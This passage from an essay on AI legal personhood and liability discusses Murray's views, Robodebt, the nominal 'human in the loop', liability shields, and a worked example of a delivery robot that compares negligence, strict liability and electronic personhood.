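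Companies are a counterexample to this narrower claim. A company has many duties and keeps records, but it has no experiences. If having no experiences disqualified AI systems, it would disqualify companies too.

The usual reply is that human beings govern companies. In *The Future of Machines*, a summary of their paper on property and personhood, Low, Wan and Wu point out that the law threatens a company with punishment to deter its directors, managers and employees, who can understand the threat and change what the company does. The company takes part in law as an agent because its people do. They see an AI system as purely technical, so they think making it the offender would dilute criminal liability "to a vanishing point". They also see "as yet no moral basis" for making AI systems persons, and they argue that the similar problems companies already cause are no reason to add more.

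Low and colleagues exaggerate when they write "purely technical", because people train AI systems, run them and decide what to use them for. Their argument is stronger if they mean that personhood would treat the system as separate from those people. Human control of a company can also be nominal, as when a director approves whatever a program recommends. Murray has the same worry about putting a human in the loop. As companies hand more decisions to AI, the contrast between a company and an AI system becomes less clear.

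A legislature could also require every AI person to have human directors, as companies do. *Property/Personhood and AI* makes equivalent governance structures a condition of granting personhood. But the machine's own legal personality would then add little. If the directors make the important decisions, the arrangement is a company that owns some software, which the law already permits. If they don't, a fine will deter the machine only if someone has designed it to protect its money.

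## Who should answer for harm done by AI, according to Murray and others?

No AI system can owe damages under present law, so when one does harm, either a human or a company answers for it or nobody does. Murray has given several examples in which nobody does, even though people take part at every stage.

### "Computer says no"

In his Asser Lecture, Murray gives the example of a bank clerk who turns a customer away and can only say "computer says no", a catchphrase from the British comedy series *Little Britain*. The clerk didn't make the decision and can't explain or change it. The bank is still a legal person, so the customer can complain to it or sue it, but nobody at the counter can act on an objection.

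Answering for a decision can mean explaining and correcting it, or paying for the harm it causes. An accountability gap exists only when nobody has to pay. The bank's customer has a different problem, which a rule about damages may not fix.

The victims of Robodebt had that problem too. Murray told his audience of solicitors in 2026 that the scheme had issued 400,000 erroneous demands, that the Australian government later refunded $1.2 billion in wrongful debts, and that people had linked several suicides to the scheme. He quoted the Royal Commission of 2023, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

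The government could legally owe money throughout, and it eventually paid. But the claimants had no official with the authority and the motive to notice that the sums were wrong. Making the program a legal person would not have fixed that, and it would have given ministers something else to blame. Murray warned of a similar risk in 2015, when he wrote that responsibility could pass from human agents.

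### The human in the loop

Governments and companies often promise to keep a human in the loop, so that the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. Murray told van den Meerssche that the idea is there "to make us feel better" and that in practice the human is "just the biological switch that the machine is pressing".

He was talking about American drone strikes in Afghanistan, which relied on the National Security Agency's tracking of mobile phones. The system detects a wanted person's SIM card, perhaps close to another on the list, and indicates that the target is therefore probably the right person. An operator in the United States, whom Murray imagined as a 23-year-old flight lieutenant, then has to authorise the strike. The lieutenant has little time, can't check how anyone gathered the data, and knows that the chain of command has already approved. Murray thought refusals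 would be very rare.

He did mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a warning of incoming American missiles in 1983 and decided it was false. But unlike the lieutenant, Petrov could see a reason for doubt, since the system showed only a handful of missiles and a real first strike would have involved far more.

In his 2026 slides, Murray applied the same worry to the courts. He contrasted a £200 million contract dispute, which would still get human lawyers and judges, with the case of a tenant who might lose their home. An algorithm would decide the tenant's case under "nominal human supervision", and the supervisor would have no incentive to depart from its decision.

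This is a problem for anyone, including Murray, who wants responsibility to stay with humans. In the interview he first gave the orthodox answer, that a person who follows an AI's advice and causes harm is still the actor and so is liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. He then conceded that the person may not have had the information to judge the risk. If the lieutenant really is a switch, blaming the lieutenant is unfair, and also useless because the next one will approve strikes in the same way.

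The best solution is to look beyond the person who approves to those who bought the system, chose what its operator would see and decided how much time the operator would have. They had real control, and the law can hold them or their employer responsible.

Murray's proposals for semi-autonomous weapons go partly in this direction. He wanted operators to know how the system gathers and processes its data. He also wanted a more robust process for authorising strikes and more political oversight of military technology. The oversight looks more promising than the extra information, which is of little use to an operator who has only seconds to read it.

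### Law instead of ethics codes

Murray's general remedy is binding law enforced by regulators. Black and Murray argued in 2019 that ethics codes could not be relied on instead, because a company will follow a legal or commercial duty when it conflicts with a voluntary commitment. Non-binding rules can work in an established profession, but AI developers have no long-standing norms of good behaviour, no settled methods for turning principles into practice, and no licensing body.

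Black and Murray's other reason was the history of internet regulation. Academics debated computer ethics through the 1980s and 1990s while governments held back from regulating the internet as a whole. By about 2010, a few large platforms were setting the rules through their contracts with users. Black and Murray expected the same to happen with AI if governments held back for another five to ten years.

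They did not want every AI product to need a licence. How early the law should step in depends, on their account, on who bears the risk and whether money can make good the harm:

- If the harm falls on individuals and money can compensate them, liability after the event is generally enough, though some cases justify requiring authorisation first, as with financial services.
- If it falls on individuals and money can't compensate them, as with a threat to life, the producer should need a licence before selling, as with medicines.
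- If it could spread through a whole system but money can still repair it, as with payment systems, the law needs both prior rules and compensation.
- If it could spread and nobody could repair it, as with nuclear power, the law should control development as well as use.

Black and Murray also saw limits to the law of negligence, under which a victim must show that somebody was careless. They noted that rules work better when a public body enforces them than when individuals have to do so in court. Robodebt illustrates this, since few people on welfare will hire a lawyer to contest a small demand.

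In the Asser Lecture Murray also proposed an International Office for AI. He told van den Meerssche that it would set global standards and resemble the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. Without it, he thought, the United States and China would each write the rules that best suited their own industry. He preferred such a body to letting the European Union set standards for everyone, which he found "quite colonial".

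An office that sets standards would not compensate anybody, so national law would still have to decide who pays. Murray also conceded that commercial interests have captured so much of the law that a law for AI is "probably not going to be any better" than an ethical framework. His case for regulation therefore depends on a legislature less captured by those interests than the ones he sees.

### A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg

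Suppose a supermarket's delivery robot swerves around a pushchair and breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing £40,000 of loss. The manufacturer had tested the software properly, the supermarket had maintained the robot, and nobody could have foreseen the swerve, which the robot had learned from experience.

| Rule | Who pays the pedestrian? | Who has reason to prevent the next injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nobody | Nobody, beyond taking ordinary care |
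| Strict liability of the producer | The manufacturer, if the robot counts as defective | The manufacturer, which can update every robot it has sold |
| Strict liability of the operator | The supermarket or its insurer | The supermarket, which chooses the robots, their routes and their speed |
| Electronic person with an insurance fund | The fund, up to its limit | Whoever pays into the fund, if contributions rise after accidents |

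Negligence law leaves a true accountability gap, and the pedestrian bears the whole loss. Product liability closes the gap only if the pedestrian can prove a defect, and the manufacturer may reply that its robots injure fewer people than human couriers do. Operator liability is simpler, because the pedestrian only has to show that the supermarket's robot caused the injury. The supermarket can then bargain with the manufacturer over who finally pays.

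The electronic person also closes the gap, provided its fund is large enough. But the robot has only the money others put in, and the amount they put in affects whether they pay to prevent accidents. Suppose the supermarket's 1,000 robots injure five people a year, causing each £40,000 in losses, and better sensors costing £100,000 a year would prevent all five injuries. A supermarket that pays in full saves £200,000 by spending £100,000, so it buys the sensors. If each robot is a separate person with £10,000 and no further insurance, five accidents cost the supermarket only £50,000. The sensors are then not worth buying for the supermarket, and the injured pedestrians bear the other £150,000.

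The limit on liability causes this result, and making the robot a legal person is only one way to get such a limit. The supermarket might get the same protection today by putting the robots in a subsidiary with few assets. If the law required full insurance for every robot, with premiums based on the fleet's accident record, the supermarket would buy the sensors whether or not the robots were legal persons.

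Murray has not said which rule he would choose. He told van den Meerssche that the choice depends on who should bear the risk and whose behaviour lawmakers want to change. He also warned that putting all the risk on developers would drive out start-ups and leave five or six dominant companies, as in the pharmaceutical industry. That supports sharing the cost with operators or through insurance. It could also support capping liability, though he did not make that argument.

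Under the more definite scheme Murray drew up with Black, liability after the event would normally be enough for an individual harm that money can compensate, such as a broken leg. A robot heavy or fast enough to kill would need approval first. Black and Murray noted that autonomous vehicles were already going through approval, because no state allowed unregulated testing on public roads.

### Would personhood shield the companies?

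In 2017, Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, gave the best-known warning that electronic personhood would create a liability shield, an arrangement that lets those who build or use a system avoid paying for the harm it does. They accepted that legislatures can make robots legal persons, but argued that the law should serve human interests and that this change would damage those interests. People could act through a robot and leave it liable for the harm.

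In *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal academic John Danaher sets out and criticises the argument made by Bryson and her co-authors. They thought robots would be a bigger problem than companies as shields against liability. Courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making the people behind a company pay its debts, but an autonomous robot may have nobody behind it.

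Courts can fail to hold anyone liable for a loss even when it is obvious who should answer for it. A group of states set up the International Tin Council, which ran out of money in 1985 after its attempt to support the price of tin collapsed. The House of Lords held that the Council's creditors could not recover its debts from the member states, because the Council had a separate legal personality.

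Danaher objected that companies can already use robots to shield themselves from liability, without any new kind of legal person. Their lawyers can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an injury, as the manufacturer and the supermarket would about the swerve. To make a case against personhood, Bryson and her co-authors needed to show that it would make this problem worse. Danaher thought it might help, because a legislature that created electronic persons would have to settle who pays, while leaving the law alone would let lawyers exploit its gaps.

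This is a good criticism of their comparison, but it does little to support the case for personhood. Danaher himself suspected that other legislation would work better, and the EU has since rewritten its product liability law without creating electronic persons. Advocates of electronic personhood now have to show that it would work better than strict liability and compulsory insurance, which is much harder than showing that it would be better than doing nothing.

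Bryson has since put her objection more broadly in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She writes that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. Copying matters in the case of the supermarket's 1,000 robots because a company could create a new debtor with every robot and decide how little money it started with. A legislature could counter this by setting a minimum fund, as it can for insurance, but it would have to keep the minimum high enough.

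Murray shares the fear that responsibility will move away from humans, though he has not worked out how a shield would work or replied to Danaher's point. He disagrees with Bryson about future machines. She says nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, but he expected sentient machines and thought the law would have to treat them as intelligent life.

### Lawyers who would consider it

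In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) still finds neither the instrumental nor the inherent ground for AI personhood sufficient, and thinks all legal systems should refrain from granting it for now. If a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm. Under these rules, someone other than the delivery robot would pay for the harm it causes, and the money would be available.

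Murray and Chesterman hold similar views on present AI systems. Both want humans to remain accountable and prefer firmer legal duties to a new kind of legal person. Chesterman is more specific about money, and Murray has said more about why the people who supervise machines so often fail to supervise them well.

In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, listed reasons for and against giving AI systems legal personality. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission said personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems an incentive to avoid liability. Its reasons against were the risk of liability shields and the complexity of letting AI hold funds and assets. The Commission made no proposal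 and found it unclear whether any AI system was advanced enough for legal personality.

Two items on the list describe the same effect, because separating developers from liability encourages innovation by shielding them. The Commission is therefore really asking how much of the cost of accidents victims should bear. Murray recognised this trade-off when he talked about start-ups. He might also agree that the question will return, since LSE predicted in its description of his 2015 lecture that concepts of personality would have to evolve as AI develops.

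The Commission raised another difficulty that strict liability avoids. If an AI system had to take reasonable care, a court would need a standard to judge it by. A reasonable human professional is an awkward standard for a system that is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Under strict operator liability, the court does not have to decide whether the delivery robot was careful.

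Lord Hodge, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture on financial technology that he saw "no reason in principle" why the law could not give a machine separate personality (Legal Futures, *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests*). He pointed out that English law has recognised the one-person company since 1897, and that a court had recognised a ruined temple's legal personality under Indian law.

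Lord Hodge's proposal was less radical than the headline suggests. He called legal personality for machines "one option". Under his proposal, a financial institution would own the machine, the machine or its owner would carry compulsory insurance, and regulators could make the institution responsible for malfunctions. Personality would mainly let the machine own the intellectual property it created. If the supermarket's robots had this status, the injured pedestrian would still claim from an insurer or a company. Murray's theory of law also allows people to create such a legal person, and Lord Hodge agreed with him that AI requires new legislation. Murray has not said whether he would accept a machine that owns property while its owner stays liable.

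### Persons on paper, and companies for AI

Some of the disagreement comes from using "personhood" for two kinds of status. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional personhood from legal identity. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, to organise liability among people, and it can abolish them. Legal identity is the status the law recognises in human beings because of what they are. The electronic person of 2017 was a fictional person. Murray's comparison with slavery concerns something closer to legal identity, so his sympathy for sentient machines does not support making a robot a legal person so that it can hold an insurance policy.

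Alexander and colleagues explain that the law already holds persons responsible for harm done by things, for example through strict liability for the animals they own. A court could treat the delivery robot much like a dog that bites. They think this approach may be manageable for today's liability cases but expect it to strain the law's coherence as some systems become more autonomous and human-like. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and neither is possible with an object. Murray has not addressed their distinction directly, though his contrast between present tools and future sentient machines fits it fairly well.

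Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes using the fictional kind of person immediately. An AI system would operate through a company with a narrowly defined purpose, under a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability. The arrangement would be reversible and could be adopted without deciding whether the AI is conscious. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

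The pedestrian's chance of compensation depends on whether the holding company guarantees all the debts of the company below it. If it does, the operator is still liable but keeps an extra set of accounts, which may make the robot's income and insurance easier to trace. If it doesn't, the supermarket can limit its liability through a thinly funded subsidiary. Brensing also discusses "orphan" AI, whose owner has disappeared. If a robot kept making deliveries after the supermarket and the manufacturer had both gone bankrupt, strict liability would not help the pedestrian, who would have no one solvent to sue. A central compensation fund could pay without the robot being a legal person.

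Brensing argues, as Murray does with his biological switch, that human responsibility becomes merely formal once people no longer make the decisions. Brensing concludes that the law needs a new category for the machine, while Murray wanted to put the human "back in command". Murray has not discussed housing AI in companies, but his account of supervision implies that the arrangement would work only if the company's directors could understand what the AI was doing and had reason to stop it.
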